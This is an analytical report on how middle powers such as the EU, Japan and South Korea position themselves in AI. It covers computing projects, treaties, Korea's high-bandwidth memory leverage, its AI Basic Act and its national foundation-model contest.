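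A country also has to keep its specialist companies. Leicht told Reed that American investors, including Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, already understand how valuable advanced manufacturing will become, while governments of the countries that have it often don't. He wants those governments to screen foreign takeovers aggressively, because a country that lets a robotics factory be sold for a few billion now could lose its share of the AI economy for decades.

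### Aligning with one power

The United Arab Emirates had money, energy and a useful location, though no equivalent of ASML. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI. Chatham House describes the arrangement as alignment from a position of strength. The country gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for investment and privileged access to American AI.

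Computing capacity is scarce enough to give countries that host data centers some bargaining power. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. A country that can quickly supply land, electricity and permits therefore offers American developers something they badly need.

Leicht argues for importing frontier AI in *Import Imperatives*. In his interview with Reed, he says a host country should ask that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale there. He favours contracts with American companies over an agreement with the American government, because a treaty could collapse in a quarrel over tariffs or defence. If Washington later tried to block foreign access, the companies would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments.

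The US government's order of June 2026 casts doubt on this plan. It made no exception for countries that host American data centres, and Anthropic would have had to comply even if it had a contract with a foreign customer. Lobbying might have shortened the ban, but not quickly enough to help a bank that was already under attack.

Countries aligned with one power can reduce the potential damage without ending the arrangement. Chatham House recommends that they specify in writing when either side may suspend it, and employ enough engineers to evaluate foreign systems and replace them. A country that hosts an American company's data centre also has some leverage, because the company can't easily move a facility that depends on local electricity. But an aligned country still depends on one government's future conduct, and it can lose access to the other power's technology.

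### Hedging between suppliers

Singapore has tried to avoid choosing between American and Chinese AI. Its national AI programme uses Qwen, a Chinese model, but it keeps close business ties with American technology companies. A country in its position can run a Chinese open-weight model in an American cloud for ordinary work, buy access to a closed American model for the hardest tasks, and keep a downloaded copy of the Chinese model in reserve.

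Japan hedges differently. Chatham House reports that the country relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing power, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank on telecommunications, and funds Japanese-language models for government services.

Hedging can fail without anyone deciding to abandon it, because staff, software and data can settle around one supplier until the second is no longer a usable backup. A government can guard against this by requiring systems to work with several suppliers' products and by arranging replacement contracts in advance. Moving a real service to the backup model for a day would be a more reliable test, since it would show what breaks.

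Procurement rules cannot stop the United States and China from objecting to hedging. Chatham House warns that a country buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may arouse the suspicion of all three, especially in defence. The State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica showed that some American officials would like partners to choose a side. Hedging also becomes less useful if the open models fall further behind. Leicht expects their lag, now about four months, to grow as American companies restrict access to their best systems.

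### Concentrating on industrial AI

Some countries may do better in fields where the leading chatbots matter less. For example, a Japanese government agency selected Noetra to build models that draw on the country's long experience with robots and its private factory records. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested, and that the industrial participants include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda.

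Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. It aims to finish a model that handles many kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, around fiscal year 2028, and a model for robots around 2030.

Competing manufacturers don't want to hand over their production data, but federated training could let them train a shared model without doing so. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes to the weights to a central computer, which combines them into a better model and sends it back to the factories. The raw data stays in the factory, but the companies still have to trust whoever combines the changes, because weight changes can reveal something about the data used in training.

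China is a stronger competitor here than the United States. It has about 4.5 times as many factory robots in operation as Japan, and its companies will keep improving their models until 2030. Noetra's best customers may therefore be the hospitals, railways and power grids that won't accept Chinese control systems and might pay extra for Japanese ones.

Noetra's American chips expose it to the same pressure as Mistral, though its models may need fewer chips than a general-purpose frontier model would. Brookings suggests that Japan and its partners stockpile processors and design their own chips for running trained models in factories. This could keep important machines working during a dispute, though they would still depend on Nvidia.

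### Pooling resources

The European Union is making the largest joint attempt to buy computing power. On 30 July 2026 it invited companies to bid for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The EU's supercomputing organisation and participating governments will buy computing time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement.

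According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four of the gigafactories would need at least 75,000 AI processors each, and the other three at least 100,000 each. If the EU built all seven, they would have at least 600,000 processors in total.

| Project | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 |
| Noetra's cluster | About 27,500 |
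| Seven EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 |
| Leicht's proposed frontier project | About 3 million |

The plans call for €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its governments and the rest from private investors. Open Future found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states were expected to match. Any further money from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

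Even €30 billion may not be enough for the gigafactories' 600,000 processors. It comes to €50,000 per processor, including a share of the building and equipment, while Leicht estimates more than $90,000 per chip for his own project. The comparison is rough, because his figure includes the extra cost of inexperience and the gigafactories could use cheaper processors. But it suggests that the EU will have to find more money or accept fewer or weaker chips.

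Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Brookings doesn't expect the first site to operate until about mid-2028. The EU still needs American processors, and CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them.

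European governments successfully pooled resources for Airbus, a project with its own money, a company responsible for delivering aircraft and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a later attempt to build a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The gigafactories are closer to Airbus, because companies will own the sites and governments will be paying customers.

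Brookings would extend this use of public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, and 0.5% of that would equal the public contribution to the gigafactories. Governments could promise part of that spending to suppliers from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and the suppliers could borrow against the orders. Leicht's warning about protection applies here, since a hospital required to buy a worse model will provide worse care. Brookings would limit this risk by concentrating on critical services and letting suppliers adapt American or Chinese open-weight models.

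Proposals for a wider coalition often include Canada, whose prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged middle powers to act together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome America's advantage through national efforts alone. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Canada has researchers and could host data centres, and its worsening relations with Washington make it more likely to join than Britain, Japan or South Korea. Brookings would start with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and lists Canada as a possible later member.

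The United States could break up a coalition by offering one member a better deal, such as large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members hand over much of their money and equipment at the start, on terms that stop them from taking it back if they leave. That would make leaving expensive, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

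### Rules and treaties

Some people want middle powers to limit what the United States and China build. Middle powers can argue for such limits at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, but the dialogue can't bind any of them, and China and the United States disagree about how large a role the UN should have.

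Campaigners have also asked governments to agree on "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Others want an international ban on superintelligence. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have set out how middle powers might obtain one. Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that, under their plan, a group of middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure if the United States refused to accept a ban.

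Leicht praises the two organisations for being honest about what a ban would require, but thinks those requirements show why it won't happen. Every member of the group would have to risk its relationship with Washington, with no way to back out, while the United States offered large rewards to whichever member left first. Governments short of money and worried about their own security would have to do this for the good of the world.

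He thinks gentler methods will fail too. The EU could once influence American technology companies through detailed rules that few politicians noticed, but AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule becomes a serious burden, an American developer can ask the White House to retaliate. The UN can do even less, since it cannot force the United States or China to accept a rule that either opposes.

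His more original claim is that these campaigns do harm. American opponents of AI regulation can call it European or globalist, which makes work harder for US safety advocates. In middle powers, campaigners ask governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause, and officials then distrust their advice on everything else. Some campaigners have even hesitated to support European computing projects because these might create another competitor in the race.

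That deprives middle powers of advice they need. Criminals will use AI against their citizens whether or not their governments can regulate the developers. Their workers may lose income to American companies that their governments can't tax. Leicht wants people who understand AI risk to work on these problems, for example by helping governments defend banks and hospitals against AI-assisted attacks.

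Leicht's view of European regulation has held up fairly well since he published it in January 2026. In May the EU agreed to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mealha. But those rules mostly concern particular uses, such as recruitment, and Leicht says his criticism of the EU's AI Act applies least to the safety rules for general-purpose models.

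Researchers also disagree about whether Europe can still influence how developers build their models. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, so other countries gain nothing. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. The second argument is stronger for tests before release, since a company that has tested a model for Europe has tested it for everyone. It is weaker if the US government tells the company not to comply.

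A slowdown would be even harder to negotiate. Leicht told Reed that an equal pause would hurt the United States more than China, because American strategy relies heavily on reaching AGI first. He considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to enforce, and would prefer a ban on AI systems that improve themselves in a closed loop without human involvement. That ban would be more precise, but inspectors would still have to find out what private laboratories were doing.

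### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined what middle powers had actually done by 30 July 2026. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant documents.

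Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had something in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding rules. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had nothing after its government withdrew a draft policy in April.

The rules rarely applied to the companies that build the models. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules in force that required developers to assess large-scale risks. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models tested. Most duties applied to organisations that use AI, or to online platforms and other companies that regulators already supervised.

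Prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. This affects when a government can act. Police usually can't enforce a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children until someone has made them, while enforcing a ban on models capable of making them requires testing the models before release.

The study covers what the documents require, not whether anyone complies, and it leaves out defence. Its four areas also draw heavily on European law, which helps the EU score well. It is still a useful test of Leicht's criticism. Most of these governments already regulate the use of AI but not its development, much as he recommends. He is criticising the campaigners who want them to do more. But few governments seem to have chosen this approach deliberately. They mostly gave new duties to existing regulators, which already oversaw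 banks, hospitals and platforms but not AI laboratories.

### Which strategies depend on a race

Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that a middle power's best strategy depends on what the leading powers think they are competing for. If they treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with trusted partners, and a middle power needs a patron. If they treat it more like oil, they will want to sell it, and a middle power mainly needs enough income to buy it. The hardest case is one in which the United States restricts its models while China gives away cheaper ones, because a country then has to decide how much the difference in quality is worth.

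| Strategy | If the first to reach AGI gains lasting dominance | If the competition is long and others stay close |
|---|---|---|
| A national model a few months behind | Little protection | Useful as a backup and for sensitive work |
| A $500 billion frontier project | Possibly the only independent protection | Probably a waste of money |
| Specialising | Useful until the winner can replace the product | Useful |
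| Aligning | Essential, but only as safe as the patron's promises | Often unnecessary, and costly if it closes other markets |
| Hedging | Weak, because second-best models count for little | Strong |
| Industrial AI | Useful for bargaining before anyone wins | Strong |
| A treaty limiting superintelligence | Most valuable, and hardest to obtain | Easier to discuss, and less urgent |

Of these strategies, the frontier project depends most heavily on the race, because it makes sense only if the best model matters enormously and the United States can't be trusted to share it. Hedging and national followers depend instead on a model several months old still being good enough.

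A bottleneck such as ASML's lithography machines is valuable, but it may not last. The United States could use advanced AI to design its own machines or rebuild other industries that it had left to allies. A plan from Forethought tries to prepare for this. Middle powers would first insist on the same commercial access to AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. While they still had economic leverage, they would use it to make sure that any future superintelligence refused to help the United States or China crush them. They would then need a way to check how it would behave, but current tests can't establish this, even when developers examine their own models.

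Treaty campaigners have the strongest case if superintelligence is near and likely to escape control, but a government that thinks it is close to a decisive lead has the least reason to stop. If China isn't racing to AGI, as the public evidence suggests, it might give up less by agreeing to a limit than American campaigners assume, though the US government would still have to restrain its own companies.

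A government can widen the use of AI and improve defences against its misuse without settling any of this. A hospital that has learned to use AI well can switch models if a better one appears. It also needs protection from hackers, regardless of which country the hackers' software comes from.

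## South Korea's memory chips and its ties to Washington and Beijing

South Korea already has the kind of bottleneck that Leicht and others tell middle powers to look for. The Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung Electronics sell about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia needs to finish its AI processors. It is less clear how much this helps the Korean government, because both companies depend on American equipment and own large factories in China.

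### What HBM does in an AI processor

When an AI model generates an answer, the processor often spends longer waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory than calculating. In an ordinary computer, the memory chips sit some distance from the processor, and relatively few wires connect the two. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack eight or more DRAM chips and join them with thousands of vertical connections. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package.

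HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. Samsung's version carries 11.7 billion bits a second on each connection, compared with at most 9.6 billion for HBM3E, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives the speed of one stack:

HBM3E: 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,230 gigabytes a second

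HBM4: 2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,000 gigabytes a second

A processor with eight stacks of HBM3E, running a model that must read 100 gigabytes of weights for each fragment of text, could write at most 98 fragments a second for one user. With HBM4, the limit would be about 240. Companies get more out of each reading of the weights by serving many users at once, but faster memory still lets the same processor produce more answers.

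Few companies make HBM, mainly because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of working, about 78% of stacks will work. At 95% per layer, only 54% will. The bottom layer, called the base die, connects the memory to the processor and needs a different manufacturing process. Samsung makes its own. SK hynix used to, but for HBM4 it relies on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

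Experience doesn't guarantee success with the next generation. SK hynix had trouble synchronising HBM4's data signals, which delayed its customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026. Samsung took advantage. The table combines revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) with the same firm's forecasts for shipments:

| Measure | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron (US) |
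|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Shipments, 2026 forecast | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Shipments, 2027 forecast | 39% | 40% | 21% |

Samsung may already earn more from HBM than SK hynix. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these estimates on regional export statistics, so the order is uncertain. Which company leads hardly matters to the Korean government, because together they keep about 80% of the market either way.

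### What would happen if Korea stopped selling

American companies would suffer most at first. Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM and Google's demand is growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026). Micron, the only American supplier, would have to make about five and a half times as much HBM to replace the Korean companies' output, which it couldn't do quickly. SK hynix broke ground in August on a $4 billion plant in Indiana, but the plant will only package HBM, and the company doesn't expect mass production there until the second half of 2029 (Lee, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, 2026). In a crisis, Washington could still direct Micron's chips to the armed forces and the most important laboratories.

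Korea would be hurt soon afterwards. According to figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), Samsung and SK hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM of all kinds in the third quarter. HBM made up about an eighth of that, based on Bernstein's estimates. A ban on HBM exports would therefore cost the companies about $16 billion a quarter and put much larger sales at risk. North American cloud companies have signed multi-year supply contracts and would presumably sue or look for other suppliers.

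Washington could also retaliate by withholding spare parts and servicing from Korean memory plants, which use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. South Korea depends on the United States for defense against North Korea as well. The United States is bound by treaty to defend the South, keeps about 28,500 troops there and extends its nuclear deterrent to the country. For these reasons, a Korean president who threatened to stop selling memory chips to American AI companies would probably not be believed.

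The United States now holds most of the bargaining power that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would otherwise give Seoul over Beijing. About a third of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 need foreign HBM, but the American export controls of December 2024 also cover HBM that Korean companies make with American technology. Seoul therefore can't offer to resume sales to China without Washington's permission.

Brookings advises middle powers not to use such positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It argues that mutual dependence should make both sides more restrained. The advice is sensible for Seoul, though Washington has shown little restraint in return.

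### Has Korea used its position?

There is no public record of the Korean government threatening to withhold HBM from anyone. Korean companies have used their bargaining power commercially, by raising prices. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027. That would raise the cost of the HBM in a processor with 288 gigabytes of it from about $4,000 to $8,850. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in its fourth quarter, partly because of memory costs, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*.

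*US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that American officials wanted a share of these profits, arguing that American demand had produced them. The report relies on one industry source, but it fits the administration's public demands for more Korean factories in the United States.

Tran makes the best case that Korea has used its position to win concessions. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. Tran argues that this gave the companies time to plan billions of dollars of investment, and that Washington had to worry about pushing Seoul towards Beijing. The waivers were valuable, but TSMC got similar treatment for its plant in Nanjing, so Washington may have just wanted to spare friendly companies.

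The waivers were also easy to revoke. In 2023 the Commerce Department gave SK hynix's Chinese plants a status that let them import American equipment indefinitely. At the end of 2025 it replaced that status with annual licences, which limit quantities and exclude upgrades or added capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

SK hynix then tried to bargain over one of those plants, a factory in Dalian that makes NAND storage memory, which it had agreed in 2020 to buy from Intel for $9 billion. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted to help pay for them with income from an expanded Dalian factory. It made the investment conditional on export licences for Dalian.

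Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seemed excited about the New York project. SK hynix argued that it only wanted to fill an empty cleanroom. But Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, wouldn't allow more American tools into China to expand or upgrade production. The department never issued the licences, though it didn't formally refuse them.

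On 4 December Solidigm's plan for a New York chip factory collapsed. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that a slowdown in the NAND market contributed, so the licences weren't the only reason. NAND is also a weaker bargaining tool than HBM because it has more suppliers, including the Chinese company Yangtze Memory. Even so, the administration badly wanted chip factories, and it still didn't relax its controls on one building in China when offered a $45 billion investment.

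### What Korea has agreed with Washington

Korea made most of its recent agreements with the United States in the autumn of 2025. On 29 October the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, promising to cooperate on AI exports, standards and research security. Under the trade terms in a joint fact sheet that November, Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States, $150 billion of it in shipbuilding, and most Korean goods would face a tariff of no more than 15%. In the same document, the United States supported Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, so Seoul was negotiating over defence and exports at the same time.

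Washington promised South Korea terms on chips no worse than those Korea's main competitors receive. Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, points out that this means equal treatment rather than an exemption. Washington could therefore put a heavy tariff on every country's memory chips without breaking the promise. *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was still relying on the promise in September 2026, when he said the Americans had given no date for announcing chip tariffs.

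On 31 October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 processors to Korea: 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. That is more than nine times what Japan's Noetra plans to use. Nvidia had good reason to please the companies that supply its memory, but it is selling these processors, and each shipment still depends on American export policy.

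OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK the same month, covering possible data centres in Korea and a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Amazon is working with SK on a data centre in the industrial city of Ulsan. Korea joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, at its launch in December 2025, about six months before the European Union.

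### The tariff dispute of 2026

US pressure continued after the agreements. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative (USTR) published *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), opening an inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity in Korea and other economies. Section 301 of US trade law allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. On 25 November the USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods. Many of these goods already faced a 12.5% tariff over forced labour, so their rate would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

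The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) treated Korea's strength in memory chips as evidence of excess capacity. In its report, USTR objected to tax breaks for chipmakers and to a target of $200 billion in annual chip exports by 2030, according to 정 (2026), in *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목*. It also said two Korean companies held more than 70% of the world DRAM market, but TrendForce's latest figures put the combined share of Samsung and SK hynix at 66.5%. "Excess capacity" is an odd description of DRAM in a year when customers have been competing to buy it, although the NAND market has weakened.

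Korea's trade ministry responded to US complaints about overcapacity by saying that companies decide how much to build according to demand. It said it would defend the 15% tariff ceiling and keep its main industrial policies, Lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*. USTR had warned that the rate could rise to 25% if consultations failed or Korea broke its commitments. A few days after the ministry's response, President Lee Jae Myung publicly defended government support for industry, according to Yi (2026) in *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*.

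The new tariff wouldn't apply to chips, because a separate law, Section 232, already covers them (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). That spares Nvidia higher memory costs and may be a sign of Korean leverage, though Taiwan's chips would presumably be exempt too. In early December Donald Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that don't build factories in the United States. If Samsung and SK hynix respond by moving more HBM production there, Seoul will lose some of its leverage.

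### Dependence on China

More than half of Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, according to Tran, though that figure probably includes chips passing through Hong Kong. Factories in China put many of these chips into phones and computers for sale elsewhere. China's share may have fallen since then because the AI boom has increased American demand. Still, no Korean government could easily replace a market of that size.

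Samsung and SK hynix also manufacture in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. By industry estimates from recent years, Xi'an produced more than a third of Samsung's NAND, and Wuxi produced more than a third of SK hynix's DRAM. The annual American licences allow the companies to keep these factories running but not to modernise them. As the equipment ages, the companies will have to decide whether to sell the factories, close them or keep making older chips in competition with Chinese firms.

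CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, increased its share of world DRAM revenue from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Controls that keep Korean factories in China from advancing may help CXMT win their customers. Korea also depends on Chinese parts and materials. Its annual imports of them rose by $30 billion, or 49%, between 2017 and 2025, and USTR complained about that as well.

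Beijing has tried to exploit the tension. After Reuters reported the trouble over Dalian, the state-run newspaper Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and said Washington was putting its own aims ahead of their interests. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the complaint has some substance despite Beijing's motives, because the United States is asking for Korean investment while restricting the businesses that could pay for it. But Koreans have reason to distrust Beijing's sympathy, because China punished Korean companies from 2016 after Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system.

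Korea is more relaxed about using Chinese AI models. In 2025 SK Telecom built its A.X 4.0 model by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Korean text. Regulators were stricter about DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data abroad. They suspended new downloads in February 2025 over privacy failings and allowed them again in April. The distinction is reasonable because a model running on a Korean company's own computers sends nothing to China.

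### The AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both regulates the industry and promotes it through support for data centres, training data and small companies. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label realistic fake images, audio and video. For "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, they must also manage risks, explain results as far as they can and provide human oversight.

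The government's decree uses the same threshold for the most powerful models as California, 10^26 training operations, and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. It doesn't have to let an outside organisation test the model.

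The law covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds, including:

- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $760 million)
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.6 million)
- an average of one million Korean users a day

The representative submits the safety reports and deals with the ministry. But the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $23,000, which is negligible for OpenAI or Google, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation is more serious, but the ministry has had little time to show how it will use that power.

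American objections to Korean digital rules have centred on other matters, chiefly proposals to regulate large online platforms, fees that video services might have to pay Korean networks, and limits on exporting detailed map data. In the November 2025 fact sheet, Korea promised that its digital rules wouldn't discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. The fact sheet doesn't name the AI Basic Act, but the promise is broad enough to cover it. Industry groups have also complained that the Act's definitions are unclear.

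The compute threshold could strain relations with Washington. American companies train most of the models large enough to reach it, so the rule will mainly affect them even though it is neutral. If the ministry ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to withdraw a model, Washington could call that a broken commitment and raise tariffs on South Korean cars. The light penalties make such a clash less likely, but they also make the law somewhat less useful.

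### Aligning, hedging or both?

Tran presents Korea as a hedger that delays firm commitments to keep its options open, and there is good evidence for this. Seoul spent years protecting its companies' factories in China, and Korean developers use Chinese models. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Korea within days of Trump's in the autumn of 2025, and President Lee went to Beijing the following January. Korea's AI researchers also grew closer to China and further from the United States between 2000 and 2021.

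The evidence for alignment is stronger on issues that involve both AI and security. Korea joined Pax Silica at the start, promised $350 billion of investment, and is equipping its data centres with Nvidia processors. Its companies comply with American limits on HBM sales even though the limits cost them money. Tran's account also predates the end of the indefinite waivers, which were its main example of successful delay.

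South Korea has aligned with the United States on defence, advanced chips and computing power, but it hedges in trade and ordinary software. It can keep hedging in memory manufacturing only as long as Washington lets it. In early November, SK hynix was still negotiating for permission to maintain its Dalian plant in 2027.

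## South Korea's state-backed AI models

South Korea sells the memory chips that frontier AI runs on, but it relies on foreign companies for the best models. In June 2025 the government launched a contest, the national AI foundation model project, to change that. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to particular jobs.) The government wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

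The science ministry picked five teams and supplied them with data and Nvidia chips. It planned to evaluate their models three times, dropping teams along the way, and to support the last two until the end of 2027.

### The first round

The ministry dropped two teams in January 2026, NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI had the lowest overall score. Its chief executive said the company had trouble getting enough chips for months, according to *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026).

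Naver Cloud, the AI arm of Korea's largest internet company, was eliminated because of doubts about its model's independence rather than its quality, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). Naver had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The ministry then changed its rules to admit the startup Motif Technologies as a replacement, which drew complaints about fairness.

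### Why the team with the best index score lost

The second round ended on 18 August, when the ministry cut Motif and kept the other three. Motif had by far the best score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores:

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | Cut |
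| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry itself said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. The ministry published averages and gaps for each category, though not the teams' individual scores, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*:

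| Category | Points available | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Motif filed a formal objection, complaining that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring. The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so the ministry apparently divided each index score by four, turning Motif's 47 into 11.75 and LG's 31 into 7.75.

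The result could have been different if the ministry had given the best model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share. LG would have received 16.5 points, 8.5 behind the best model. It could have gained at most 7.4 points on Motif from experts and users together, so Motif would have finished ahead unless LG outscored it on the other 15 benchmark points.

The ministry's formula valued every index point equally, so it wasn't unfair in itself. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had shown outstanding technology but did somewhat worse on usability. The ministry also said the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. It praised LG for reliability, SK Telecom for its large commercial services and Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum.

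Those are good reasons to choose a supplier, but odd ones for eliminating the strongest model from a contest to catch up with the world's best. Motif also asked whether the testers knew which company had made each model. If they did, a startup would be at the greatest disadvantage.

Ten days after the cut, two of the three groups the ministry chose to run a free public AI service were planning to use Motif 3. The service's rules require operators to use other companies' models as well as their own, so this is only a mild endorsement, but it is somewhat at odds with the ministry's doubts about usability.

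Motif said it wanted more transparency, not reinstatement. It is now working on Motif 4 and aims to reach the world's top five.

Ryu said the second-round models had narrowed the gap with the world's best and strengthened Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers. Epoch AI put all four on its list of "notable" models. That is a respectable result, but a model can qualify through wide use, heavy citation or a high training cost as well as through record performance. Korea had eight notable models in 2025, far fewer than the United States or China.

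### How the target slipped

The ministry measures its 95% target against models released in the previous six months, so it rises whenever an American laboratory makes an advance. Anthropic made a large advance in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Ryu said afterwards that officials and Korean companies agreed the competition had entered a completely different phase.

The 95% target was also vague, because whether a Korean team met it would depend on the test. China's GLM-5.2, for example, matched the leading models on one test but fell far behind on another.

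Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, admitted in August that an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer be valid in a field that changes every three to six months. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, was more critical, writing that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy." His criticism had some merit, although few governments foresaw how capable Mythos would be.

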